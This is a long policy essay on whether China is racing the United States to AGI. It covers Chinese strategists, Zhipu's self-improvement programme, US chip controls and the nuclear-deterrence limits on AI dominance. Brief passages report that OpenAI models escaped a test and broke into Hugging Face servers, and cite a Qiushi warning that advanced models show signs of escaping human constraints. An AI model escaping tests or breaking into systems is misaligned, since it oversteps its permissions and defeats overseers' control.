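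Lu Chuanying, the Tongji professor, writes that the US and China are taking different routes to AGI. He compares them in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of five essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). It was published in June by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019. On what Lu calls the American "model-centric path", a few large companies concentrate computing power and try to reach AGI by making ever better models. The Chinese state follows a "general-purpose infrastructure path", connecting computing networks, data and places to use AI while leaving room for several technical approaches. Lu thinks the American path is faster but could stall if its main method fails. He describes the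 Chinese path as steadier but difficult to coordinate, with breakthroughs that are hard to predict.

Lu also writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. The same claim appears in the Chinese version of the essay, so it is not a translation error. The claim conflicts with the Five-Year Plan published three months earlier. Lu may have written before the plan came out, since the latest Chinese policy he cites is from January, or he may still read the term in its older sense. But he reads a great deal into American documents. He dates systematic American preparation for AGI to a 2016 Obama administration report, although the report put general AI at least decades away. American analysts can make the same mistake when they read a plan for AGI into a broad Chinese policy.

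His comparison is better evidence about priorities than about the final goal. He describes the Chinese approach as a "pathway toward AGI" and AGI itself as a strategic asset that needs long-term, high-risk investment. Some developers expect widespread use to produce AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* reports that developers in Wuhan hope data from all of a city's activity will bring it about, and that AI will then keep improving as people use it. An article in The Wire China therefore calls it a misconception that Beijing's focus on economic use means it does not believe in AGI.

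That is a fair warning, but AI Plus still takes computing power away from any effort to reach superintelligence first, because chips that serve hospitals and factories are not available for training the next model. Beijing has made that trade-off national policy, which a government in a hurry would be reluctant to do. The CISS essays also give little sign of a race. Two of them list loss of control over advanced AI among the risks the countries share, but none discusses superintelligence as something either country might win.

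### Winning by being cheap

Some Chinese strategists write about beating the United States. One is Di Dongsheng, a professor and deputy dean at Renmin University in Beijing who often meets officials from the economic planning agency and the foreign ministry. The plan he set out in *China's AI Strategy* in September 2025 is openly competitive but has almost nothing to do with superintelligence.

Di compares the American approach to a Daoist search for immortality, in which a model suddenly attains enlightenment and becomes godlike. He says Chinese AI is more like an experienced craftsman who gets better at one trade after another. He suspects that the singularity, when machines surpass human abilities, may never arrive, and that the dream of it comforts American companies as Chinese rivals overtake them. He expects the AI bubble to burst before 2030.

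Di argues that the contest will be decided among the more than six billion people who live outside China and the United States, because whichever country's AI learns from their data and earns money from them will improve faster. He therefore thinks China should use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get other governments to adopt its AI products, including cars, household robots, medical systems and "even military operational systems". It should accept losses if necessary, and encourage its developers to give models away. Di calls this "encircling the cities from the countryside", Mao Zedong's phrase for his own strategy in the civil war. Liu Shaoshan, a leading Chinese researcher on AI in robots, makes a related proposal in *Going Global*. He believes that American barriers to trade and technology have given Chinese AI a strategic opening abroad.

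Whether this is a race depends on the definition, and Americans use different ones. David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and by that standard Di is certainly racing. He also has political ambitions. In *China's AI Moment*, he expects Chinese models and social media to let China shape their users' values and ideologies, which gives democracies a reason to compete. But his plan involves slow gains in many markets, some of which China could later lose. It does not require China to reach superintelligence first, and a strategist who expected a sudden, decisive breakthrough would not advise spending so much on household robots.

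### Laboratories that want AGI

Many of the people building Chinese AI are more ambitious than the official plans. DeepSeek is the best-known laboratory with AGI as its explicit goal, but Qian shows that many others share it. They include Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai abroad), the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and several leading scientists at state-backed institutes.

Anthropic and OpenAI expect to reach AGI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over coding and AI research so that each model helps to build a better one. Many Chinese researchers think AGI also requires a machine to act in the physical world. It would perceive its surroundings in several ways, predict what its actions will do, carry them out with a robot body and learn from the results. This loop takes far longer than one that runs inside a data centre.

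Qian suggests that a shortage of chips has made the theory that AGI needs robots attractive in China, which has plenty of factories and robots. If she is right, better access to chips could weaken the theory's appeal. For now, the theory gives China less reason to fear an American lead in software, because people who believe it will not expect the United States to reach AGI through coding alone.

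Still, Chinese laboratories are automating their own work. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither called this recursive self-improvement, and other Chinese companies considered MiniMax purely commercial. Qian concludes that analysts who search speeches for "AGI" will miss some of the most relevant work, because companies have good reasons to automate programming whatever they believe about AGI.

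Zhipu has been much more open about its plans since the summer of 2026. In July its founder, Tang Jie, announced an AGI research programme called Touch High in a letter to employees, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). In September the company raised about HK$39.3 billion (roughly $5 billion) after costs. 华尔街见闻's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* ("Zhipu gives an early look at GLM-6.0") reports that about 60 percent of this will go to the next model, computing infrastructure and what Zhipu calls "fully self-training".

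Under this method, each model trains in an environment that the previous model built. The previous model produces training data by playing against copies of itself and checking the results, while people inspect samples. It turns real tasks into exercises, tries to solve them and writes the programs that grade the answers. It also rewrites parts of the software that models run on.

Zhipu has demonstrated the software part. According to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) ("Zhipu has achieved the smallest loop of RSI"), the company's GLM-5.3-Flash model took two weeks to roughly triple the amount of work its own serving system could handle. In one case it traced a delay to a fault in how data moved between chips, and the fix cut the time lost from more than 30 percent to under 1 percent. The improvement made the model cheaper to run but no more intelligent. Tang said Zhipu was still far from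 recursive self-improvement, although "the smallest loop" now existed. People still set the goals and reviewed every risky change.

Another Chinese developer, Tencent's chief AI scientist, called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post describes Chinese companies as increasingly convinced of AGI but not of superintelligence. Tang regards recursive self-improvement as a critical path to AGI, but *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that he also warned of new risks to human oversight.

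These statements show that some Chinese companies are trying to do what American laboratories consider the key to rapid progress. They are weaker evidence of a national race. Zhipu announced its plan to shareholders and is paying for it with their money, so it had a reason to make the plan sound exciting. It spent 2.13 billion yuan, a little over $300 million, on research and development in the first half of 2026 (National Business Daily, 2026). Zhipu executives list five stages of AI, ending with "self-evolving" AI, and place the company around the second. The company will spend about $3 billion from its September fundraising on its next model and computing, while the American Stargate project alone plans to spend $500 billion on computing.

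The state does fund some AGI research. It supports institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and local governments pay for training grounds where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks. Qian finds that state-backed laboratories present their AGI research as a contribution to AI Plus, much as scientists elsewhere fit their proposals to their funders' priorities. If so, the government supports AGI partly because scientists persuaded it to. These institutes could give a future leadership a head start if it decided to race, but they are not evidence that the current leadership has decided to.

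Chinese developers also know they are behind. In January 2026 several laboratory leaders said they trailed the best closed American models and that the gap might grow, according to Caixin Global's *AI industry at a turning point as chatbots hit their limits* (2026). In the autumn Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the dangers Americans were debating. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, quotes him as saying Chinese model makers "may need to speed up their pace". He was calling for China to catch up, but Huawei sells AI chips and would want that in any case.

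### The *Qiushi* essay on an intelligence explosion

On 16 November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. After discussing deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, the author writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The author adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival.

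Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs. But it is one sentence in a long essay not signed by a senior leader, and it could be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also take *zhineng baofa*, the phrase for "intelligence explosion", to mean just a burst of progress in AI. The rest of the essay supports the stronger meaning, since the author also says advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning on 27 November, so the editors evidently did not consider it a mistake.

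Other official texts differ in how much weight they give the danger. Beijing's AI safety framework warns that AI may begin to accelerate its own development, according to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026). Thorbecke adds that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in September that did not mention extinction. His first concern was that AI would undermine social stability through deepfakes and influence campaigns, and his second was cyberattacks. The broadcaster CNA found in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

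The *Qiushi* author recommends giving industry room to experiment, setting red lines that nobody may cross and always keeping AI under human control, but does not ask anyone to slow down. Earlier, in July, after OpenAI models had escaped a test and broken into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face, a commentator on the *Qiushi* website accepted that loss of control was a real risk but said that refusing to develop AI was not the answer.

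The essay also does not mention American dominance. It blames "individual countries" for export controls and for forming small clubs outside the United Nations, but names the United States only once, alongside Europe, in a passage on individual rights. It describes an intelligence explosion as a danger to everybody and does not discuss who might gain from it, though a party journal could easily have warned that Washington would use one to rule the world.

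The author wants cooperation to begin with less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. These would be strange priorities for a government that expected an intelligence explosion soon. But the essay does introduce party officials to the idea of an intelligence explosion, on which the American case for racing depends. If they come to believe that one is near and that someone can control it, they may start to care who achieves it first.

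### What would settle the matter

A secret state programme would be the clearest proof of a race, but also the hardest to find. Signs of one might include leading researchers who stop publishing and travelling, or large data centres with no known customers. The lack of such signs is only weak evidence against a programme, because a well-run one would hide them. However, China's shortage of chips makes concealment harder. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the Asia Society's account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, through partners abroad, and a government would not choose to train its most important model in another country if it wanted to keep it secret.

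The distribution of compute inside China is easier to observe. Companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu compete for chips and use many of them to serve customers. If Beijing took chips from these companies for a single project, and let AI Plus miss its targets as a result, that would be a strong sign of a race. New state data centres would be a much weaker sign, because wider use of AI also requires them.

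Chinese developers still give away some of their best models. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 were available with their full weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, when Zhou Li discussed them in a September 2026 essay for a Beijing reading club. Releasing the weights helps China win customers, as Di recommends, but it also gives the models to American laboratories. A state racing for a decisive advantage would want to stop these releases. Laboratory leaders told the Asia Society that they had felt no government pressure to stop them, although Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exports of advanced models.

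If Beijing imposes those limits, it may have reasons other than a race to superintelligence. It might want to protect trade secrets, keep dangerous cyber tools from criminals or gain something to bargain with, and Washington has restricted its own models for similar reasons. The limits would be much better evidence of a race if they hurt the companies' sales and came with a concentration of chips, or if instructions to officials described reaching superintelligence first as a national goal.

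## Whether American controls and declarations made China speed up

If American policy is pushing China to move faster, Chinese behaviour should change after American moves, and by more than earlier trends would suggest. China can retaliate, for example by withholding minerals, or replace American chips with its own. It can also spend more and take more risks to reach AGI before the United States. Only this last response would be the race that critics of the American case warn about, but most of the evidence concerns chips.

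| Date | In Washington | In Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | | First national plan for self-reliance in chips |
| 2014 | | First national chip fund, 139 billion yuan |
| 2015 | | "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan that gives priority to chips |
| July 2017 | | AI plan, with a target of a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030 |
| April 2018 and May 2019 | Bans on selling American parts to ZTE, then to Huawei | Second chip fund, 204 billion yuan (October 2019) |
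| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Complaint to the World Trade Organization (December) |
| October 2023 | Controls on the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China | |
| May 2024 | | Third chip fund, 344 billion yuan |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, one day later |
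| July 2025 | Permission to sell Nvidia's H20 again | Official discouragement of purchases |
| September 2025 | Restrictions on subsidiaries of listed companies | Broad controls on rare earths (October), before both sides suspend their measures for a year |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200, for 25 percent of the revenue | A requirement that companies get approval to buy it |
| 16 November 2026 | Licences for renting advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies | A threat of countermeasures |

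### Plans that came before the controls

The dates of Beijing's early plans support Anthropic's point that China's industrial policy is older than the US controls. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* (2025), Beijing first made self-reliance in chips part of a national plan in 1986 and revived the aim in 2014. That year's chip fund was worth about $22 billion. China's 2017 AI plan called AI "a new focal point of international competition". At the time, Washington had no general controls on AI chips, and neither American party had adopted the argument that democracies should keep a lead in AI.

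However, American pressure on Chinese technology companies began before October 2022. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from selling parts to ZTE, a maker of phones and network equipment, because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks, and the ban lasted until July. In 2019 the department added Huawei to its Entity List. That same year, according to the Jamestown Foundation, China's national science foundation paid six leading scholars and dozens of researchers to study "chokepoint" technologies, the foreign products that China could not do without. Some of the country's most senior decision makers read the results, and one of the papers anticipated the party commission on science and technology that Beijing set up in 2023.

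The second chip fund may not have been a response to the bans. It was 47 percent larger than the first and came five months after Huawei's listing, but Bloomberg had reported plans for a fund of about that size in March 2018, a month before the ZTE ban. The chokepoint research is better evidence of American influence, because its subject was dependence on foreign suppliers.

### What changed after October 2022

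The third chip fund, at 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), is 69 percent larger than the second, but it has a registered life of 15 years, against ten for each of the earlier two. Its size is therefore weaker evidence of a sharp response to the controls than it first appears. Spread evenly, the money comes to about 23 billion yuan a year, up from 20 billion. Such funds usually invest most of their money early, so the actual increase in yearly spending is probably larger than that, though less than 69 percent.

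Purchases of chipmaking machines followed a similar pattern. SEMI, the industry's trade association, put sales of this equipment in China at $28.3 billion in 2022 and $49.6 billion in 2024, an increase of 75 percent. But sales had already more than doubled between 2019 and 2021, from $13.5 billion to $29.6 billion. Some of the later increase came from factories stockpiling machines because they expected tighter controls. The controls therefore did speed up purchases, but partly by bringing forward orders that the factories would have placed anyway.

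Chinese chipmaking had also advanced before the controls. In July 2022 the analysis company TechInsights found that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was making a chip with features of the 7-nanometre generation, which many observers had thought it could not do. Huawei surprised US officials in August 2023 with a phone built around such a chip, but SMIC had developed much of the method before the October 2022 controls.

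The controls probably did more to change who bought Chinese chips. Before 2022, companies such as Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to choose Huawei's AI chips over Nvidia's, which were faster and came with software that engineers already knew. The government could pay for factories, but it could not easily persuade these companies to buy an inferior product. Once the best American chips were unavailable, Chinese suppliers gained large customers, who brought revenue and had engineers who would find faults and write software. The Jamestown Foundation says that Beijing has sped up its push for self-reliance over the past decade, and "especially" since the American controls.

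Gaps in the controls weakened this effect. Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and some obtained smuggled ones. Anthropic cites a case in which American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. A company that can rent the best American chips in Malaysia has less need for Huawei's. Strict controls may therefore slow Chinese AI more, and push Chinese companies harder towards domestic chips, than the controls from 2022 to 2026 did.

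### The chips that Beijing would not buy

In 2025 Washington relaxed some controls, and China bought less than it was allowed to. Nvidia announced in mid-July that it could sell the H20 again. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and in August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid it. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding had to use domestic AI chips. In December President Trump cleared the much more powerful H200 for sale, and Beijing then put conditions on its purchase.

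Beijing chose to protect the market for Chinese chips, even though this left its AI developers with less computing power at home. A government trying to reach superintelligence first would probably take nearly any advanced chip it could get. Beijing seems to care more about independence than speed, and its choice is some of the best evidence that American policy had not pushed China into an all-out race by early 2026.

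China may have had other reasons to refuse the chips. Members of Congress had proposed that exported chips report their location, so Chinese officials had some reason to worry about surveillance. They may also have refused the chips to seek better ones in negotiations. The refusal hurt Chinese developers less than it seems, because they could still train their most advanced models on rented chips abroad.

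The rule of November 2026 makes that last option harder. If Beijing now lets its companies buy large numbers of H200s, speed has become more important to it, but if it keeps the restrictions while its laboratories run short of chips, independence still comes first.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Anthropic's figures put Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. They show that China is not catching up in chips, but it may still have sped up. Huawei's percentage would halve even if it produced 50 percent more computing power in 2027, as long as Nvidia tripled its own output.

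Huawei does seem to be growing quickly. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that it planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as the year before. That number is a production target, and the 4 and 2 percent figures also come from company roadmaps. Those percentages leave out other Chinese chipmakers, but they also leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the overall American advantage may be larger than the comparison with Nvidia suggests.

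The controls also bring customers to Huawei and give Beijing a reason to spend more, but they keep the best lithography machines out of Chinese factories. Anthropic adds that China cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory at scale, and an AI chip without enough of this fast memory spends much of its time waiting for data. China may therefore be working harder because of the controls and still producing fewer good chips than it would have without them. Output matters most for the size of the American lead, but effort and willingness to take risks matter more for the charge that Washington provokes a race.

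Running finished models on Chinese chips has been easier than training new ones. Training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks or months, and a fault in a few can interrupt the rest. Once a model is finished, companies can split the work of answering users among many smaller groups of chips. In February 2025 Huawei's cloud business began offering DeepSeek's models on its Ascend chips. By December 2026, according to TechNode, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Serving customers with Ascend chips can also help with training, because each one may free an Nvidia chip for research.

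China's AI data centres are still small by American standards. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

In his ChinAI newsletter, Jeffrey Ding repeats an earlier warning that the controls may hasten an independent Chinese industry for high-end chips, and may rearrange supply chains so that future controls have less effect. He does not claim that China has already escaped the controls. These harms would come late, and Ding writes that they matter more, and the benefits of the controls less, if AI takes a decade or more to have a large effect. He expects it to take that long because of his research on how slowly technologies spread. Anthropic expects the decisive years to come much sooner, so it and Ding could agree on every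 figure for Huawei and still disagree about the controls.

In her interview with Guancha.cn, Cai Cuihong declined to predict that pressure would strengthen Chinese AI. She also cited Stanford's AI Index, which put private AI investment in the United States in 2025 at about 23 times that in China. The figure excludes Chinese government funds, so the real gap is smaller. Even so, three years of American controls had not led private investors in China to spend nearly as much as those in the United States.

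### The rule before the Shenzhen summit

The Trump administration tightened its export controls on 16 November 2026, as the president left for Asia (*US to curb China's access to AI chips*, The Straits Times, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which the Commerce Department said posed a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips would end up in China. Data centres anywhere in the world also need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

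Beijing condemned the rule the next day, hours before Trump was due in Shenzhen. A Chinese spokesman called it "typical economic coercion" that goes against the two countries' common understandings and harms Chinese companies (Deccan Chronicle, *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit*, 2026). China also promised "necessary measures" as a deadline for a minerals deal approached (Stan, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, 2026). In these statements, China complains about trade and broken understandings but does not accuse Washington of seeking permanent power through superintelligence. However, foreign ministry statements rely so much on stock phrases that they reveal little about what leaders fear.

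Three weeks after the rule, it is too early to tell whether it has made China speed up. Announcements from Chinese companies since then are poor evidence, because the work behind them usually began before the rule. DeepSeek, for example, could not have adapted its software to Huawei's chips in the two or three weeks between the rule and the company's statement about them.

### Separating words from acts

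Even a clear acceleration after October 2022 would not show that American declarations caused it. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that in some technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible", rather than stay just a couple of generations ahead as it had before. The chip controls followed three weeks later. A Chinese official who then asked for more chip funding could have been reacting to the speech, the loss of the chips, or both.

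American controls and declarations may also reinforce each other. A chip ban seems more threatening when American officials also talk of dominance, and the ban makes that talk easier to believe. Any change in China after October 2022 therefore combines the earlier trend, the separate effects of the ban and the talk, and any extra effect of the two together. Analysts cannot separate these by studying a single event, so they need cases in which Washington used only controls or only declarations.

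| | Little talk of dominance | Open talk of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington tightens restrictions** | ZTE ban, April 2018 | First chip controls, October 2022 |
| **Washington loosens restrictions** | ZTE ban lifted, July 2018 | H20 sales resume, July 2025 |

The ZTE ban shows that a US restriction can make China work harder on chips even when Washington has not declared an aim of dominance. Washington presented the ban as a punishment for breaking sanctions, and few people in either government were discussing AGI. Chinese leaders still concluded that they depended too heavily on American suppliers, and they called for self-reliance in core technologies in the same month as the ban. They were reacting to the ban itself, so a more tactful explanation from Washington would probably have changed little.

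In July 2025, by contrast, the United States eased a control while a senior official made provocative remarks, and the remarks seem to have mattered. The day after Nvidia announced that it would resume sales of its H20 chip, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". He also said that China was not getting America's best chips, or even its third best. The Financial Times reported in August that some Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting, and that regulators had responded by discouraging purchases of the H20.

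Lutnick's remarks are the clearest case of an American statement that may have changed Chinese policy while US restrictions were loosening. But he was talking about commercial dependence, not irreversible power gained through superintelligence, and China responded by buying fewer American chips rather than starting a race to AGI. Beijing could have adopted the same policy without his remarks, because it was worried about security and wanted to help Huawei.

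Another way to separate the causes is to compare the responses each would produce. A chip ban gives China a reason to build chip factories whatever it believes about AGI, while a fear that the United States will lock in its power gives China a reason to fund AGI projects, keep its models secret and accept more danger, even if Nvidia could sell there freely. Most of the changes since 2022 are the kind a chip ban would cause. The main official change on AGI was its appearance in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. That followed the controls, the American declarations and DeepSeek's success, so any of the three could explain it.

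Dates can rule out some causes. The third chip fund cannot have been a reply to Aschenbrenner's essays, because Beijing registered it in May 2024, before he published them. Dates are less help in separating the effect of the congressional commission's call for an AGI programme from that of the next round of chip controls, because the call came out on 19 November 2024 and the controls followed on 2 December.

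France and Japan hear the same American talk of technological dominance as China, but they can buy Nvidia's chips. Cai Cuihong told Guancha.cn that such countries fear losing technological choice and industrial autonomy as models, computing power and platforms become more concentrated. If they also spend more on independent AI after American declarations, part of China's drive may come from the declarations, or simply from the technology's value, rather than from the ban. But they are American allies and have less to fear from an American lead than China does.

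Researchers could also run a survey that varies American declarations and controls separately. Some Chinese respondents would read about a chip ban that Washington justified only by military risk, and others about the same ban with a declared aim of permanent superiority. Two more groups would each read one of these justifications without the ban. Differences between the groups would show how much the declared aim added to the sense of threat, at least among ordinary people.

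### How each public reads the other

Experiments of this kind already exist for military disputes. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) used parallel 2016 surveys of the public in China and the United States. Respondents read about a confrontation between the two countries, set either in the South China Sea or around Hawaii, and judged what each side intended. The researchers asked some respondents to consider first how the other side saw the situation, to test the idea, which goes back to Butterfield, that rivals would calm down if they understood each other's fears.

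Respondents in both the United States and China tended to see their own country's actions as defensive and the other's as offensive, which the spiral model predicts. The pattern was stronger in China, where respondents viewed American intentions far more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese ones. Considering the other side's view made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more willing to escalate after the United States had backed off, apparently because they took the American step as a sign of weakness.

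The result makes sense if people draw on their own beliefs when they imagine another person's thoughts. Someone who thinks Washington wants to keep China down will picture an American planner with that aim, and will then see a pause in American pressure as a tactic or a loss of resolve. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, found a related limit in a survey of 839 Americans. She asked half of them why they felt threatened by climate change or illegal immigration, and asked the other half to guess such people's reasons. Only guessers who themselves believed the issue was dangerous did better than chance. Americans who see nothing dangerous in an American lead may therefore misjudge why Chinese leaders fear one, even if they try hard to understand.

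These suspicions are difficult to reduce. For *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed people in both countries in 2020 and 2023. They reminded respondents of things that should in theory ease the security dilemma, such as the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, the two economies' dependence on each other, and how each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the reminders helped much.

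None of these studies covered AI, chips or an American claim to lasting dominance, so they cannot show that the American case for a lead made China speed up. The 2016 results may also be out of date. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who considered China an enemy reached 42 percent in 2024, so American respondents might now react more as the Chinese respondents did.

It is also uncertain how closely the public's reactions match those of the people who decide on chip funds and AI laboratories. Some evidence suggests that leaders think much as other people do. In a 2022 study, Kertzer compared 162 experimental effects measured on both political elites and the public, and found that political scientists had exaggerated the differences between the two groups. Leaders also decide in groups, which may make them harder to reassure. Kertzer and three other researchers reported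 in 2025 that groups began with a higher estimate of an opponent's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less in response to new information. But members of China's Politburo do not take part in such studies. They have intelligence reports that the public never sees, and they rose through a party that has taught them for decades to expect American hostility.

Public opinion can also limit what leaders can do. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2018) used a 2015 survey in China to test how a leader might justify concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose when the leader cited the cost of conflict to China's development, accepted mediation by the United Nations or appealed to China's peaceful identity. It fell below its starting level when the leader backed down under American military threats, especially among nationalists. If the same is true of chips, an American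 boast could make it embarrassing for Beijing to be seen buying what Washington offers, as may have happened with the H20. But China's censors have considerable control over which boasts the public hears, so its leaders can often avoid this pressure when they want to buy.

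## Whether an AI lead could become lasting dominance

American and Chinese fears both depend on a lead in AI becoming permanent. If the country behind could catch up within a few years, as countries have with most technologies, coming second would be damaging, but neither side would need to take great risks to avoid it.

### From a few months to a decisive advantage

Most serious estimates for 2026 put the US lead at four to nine months. A lead of that size matters little while progress is steady, but it could matter much more once AI systems do most AI research. The first country to reach that point could make years' worth of progress in the months before its rival reached it too.

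Suppose that AI takes over the research in the United States eight months before it does in China, and that each country's progress becomes ten times as fast once this happens. Suppose also that progress stops after the equivalent of ten years at the old pace, because chips, electricity or slow experiments hold it back. The table shows each country's position in months of progress at the old pace, counted from the point where AI takes over the research.

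| Months after the US reaches that point | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8 | 8 |
| 8 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 12 | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| 16 | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 | 0 |

The gap grows to nearly seven years' worth of progress and then disappears. Without a ceiling, it would stay at that size. If China had too few chips to speed up more than fivefold, the gap would keep growing by five months' worth of progress every month until the United States reached the ceiling. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how people who agree about the size of today's lead can disagree about how much it matters.

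If the gap is going to close, the leader can gain lasting dominance only by using its brief advantage to do something its rival cannot later undo. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all military invention. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt led the national commission of 2021, and Alexandr Wang took out the advertisement about the "AI War".) It might produce cyberweapons or drones that let a state subdue its enemies without touching their nuclear forces. It might also produce a missile shield, or sensors that can find submarines throughout the oceans, and so cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. The paper calls this last outcome a "strategic monopoly", and it is the only one that would leave a nuclear power at the winner's mercy.

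### What nuclear weapons prevent

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has not been able to force the Kim family to stop building them.

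Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. Chinese leaders would care more about their own survival than Americans would about removing them.

To escape this, the leader in AI would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. The attacker would need to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at the same moment, with no chance to rehearse. If there are 100 targets and each strike independently has a 99 percent chance of success, the chance that all succeed is only 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per strike it is 90 percent, which still leaves one chance in ten of losing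 a city. Fearon makes the stronger point that no attacker could know whether the true success rate per strike was 99.9 percent or 90.

A threatened state has many ways to protect its nuclear deterrent. It can build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and move its forces along random routes. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai. Against a missile shield, a state could use weapons that change course in flight, or smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country in advance. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences.

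Someone can always reply that a superintelligence would find a way around each of these measures. Fearon calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go. He adds that if AI gave its owner unlimited powers, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers.

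His argument is weaker when time is short, because a state surprised by a sudden gap like the one in the table might not have enough time for countermeasures. But the leader would need time too, because even a brilliant design for a sensor or interceptor has to go through factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. The defender has the easier job, since a few surviving weapons are enough to deter.

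If Fearon is right, the worst versions of both fears are unlikely. The Chinese Communist Party could not use AI to conquer the United States, and Washington could not use it to overthrow the party. Countries without nuclear weapons have much less protection. A nuclear deterrent also would not prevent the outcome Lu and Cai describe, in which China is stuck in the second rank because others control the tools for catching up.

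If nuclear weapons keep foreign armies out, they also protect a dictatorship that has used AI to make itself safe from its own people, which is a problem for the argument that democracies should lead in AI. An American lead might stop Beijing from exporting such a system but could not remove it from China.

### Slow adoption and stolen models

Jeffrey Ding's doubts come from economic history. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy gains more than the one that leads in inventing it, contrary to the common view that a country rises by dominating an important new industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States grew faster by using machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another, which it could do because it trained large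 numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, where businesses used computers more widely.

If AI follows this pattern, the United States could have the best models and still fall behind a China that used slightly worse ones in every factory and hospital, which is the goal of AI Plus. A country that adopted AI slowly in one decade could also do better in the next.

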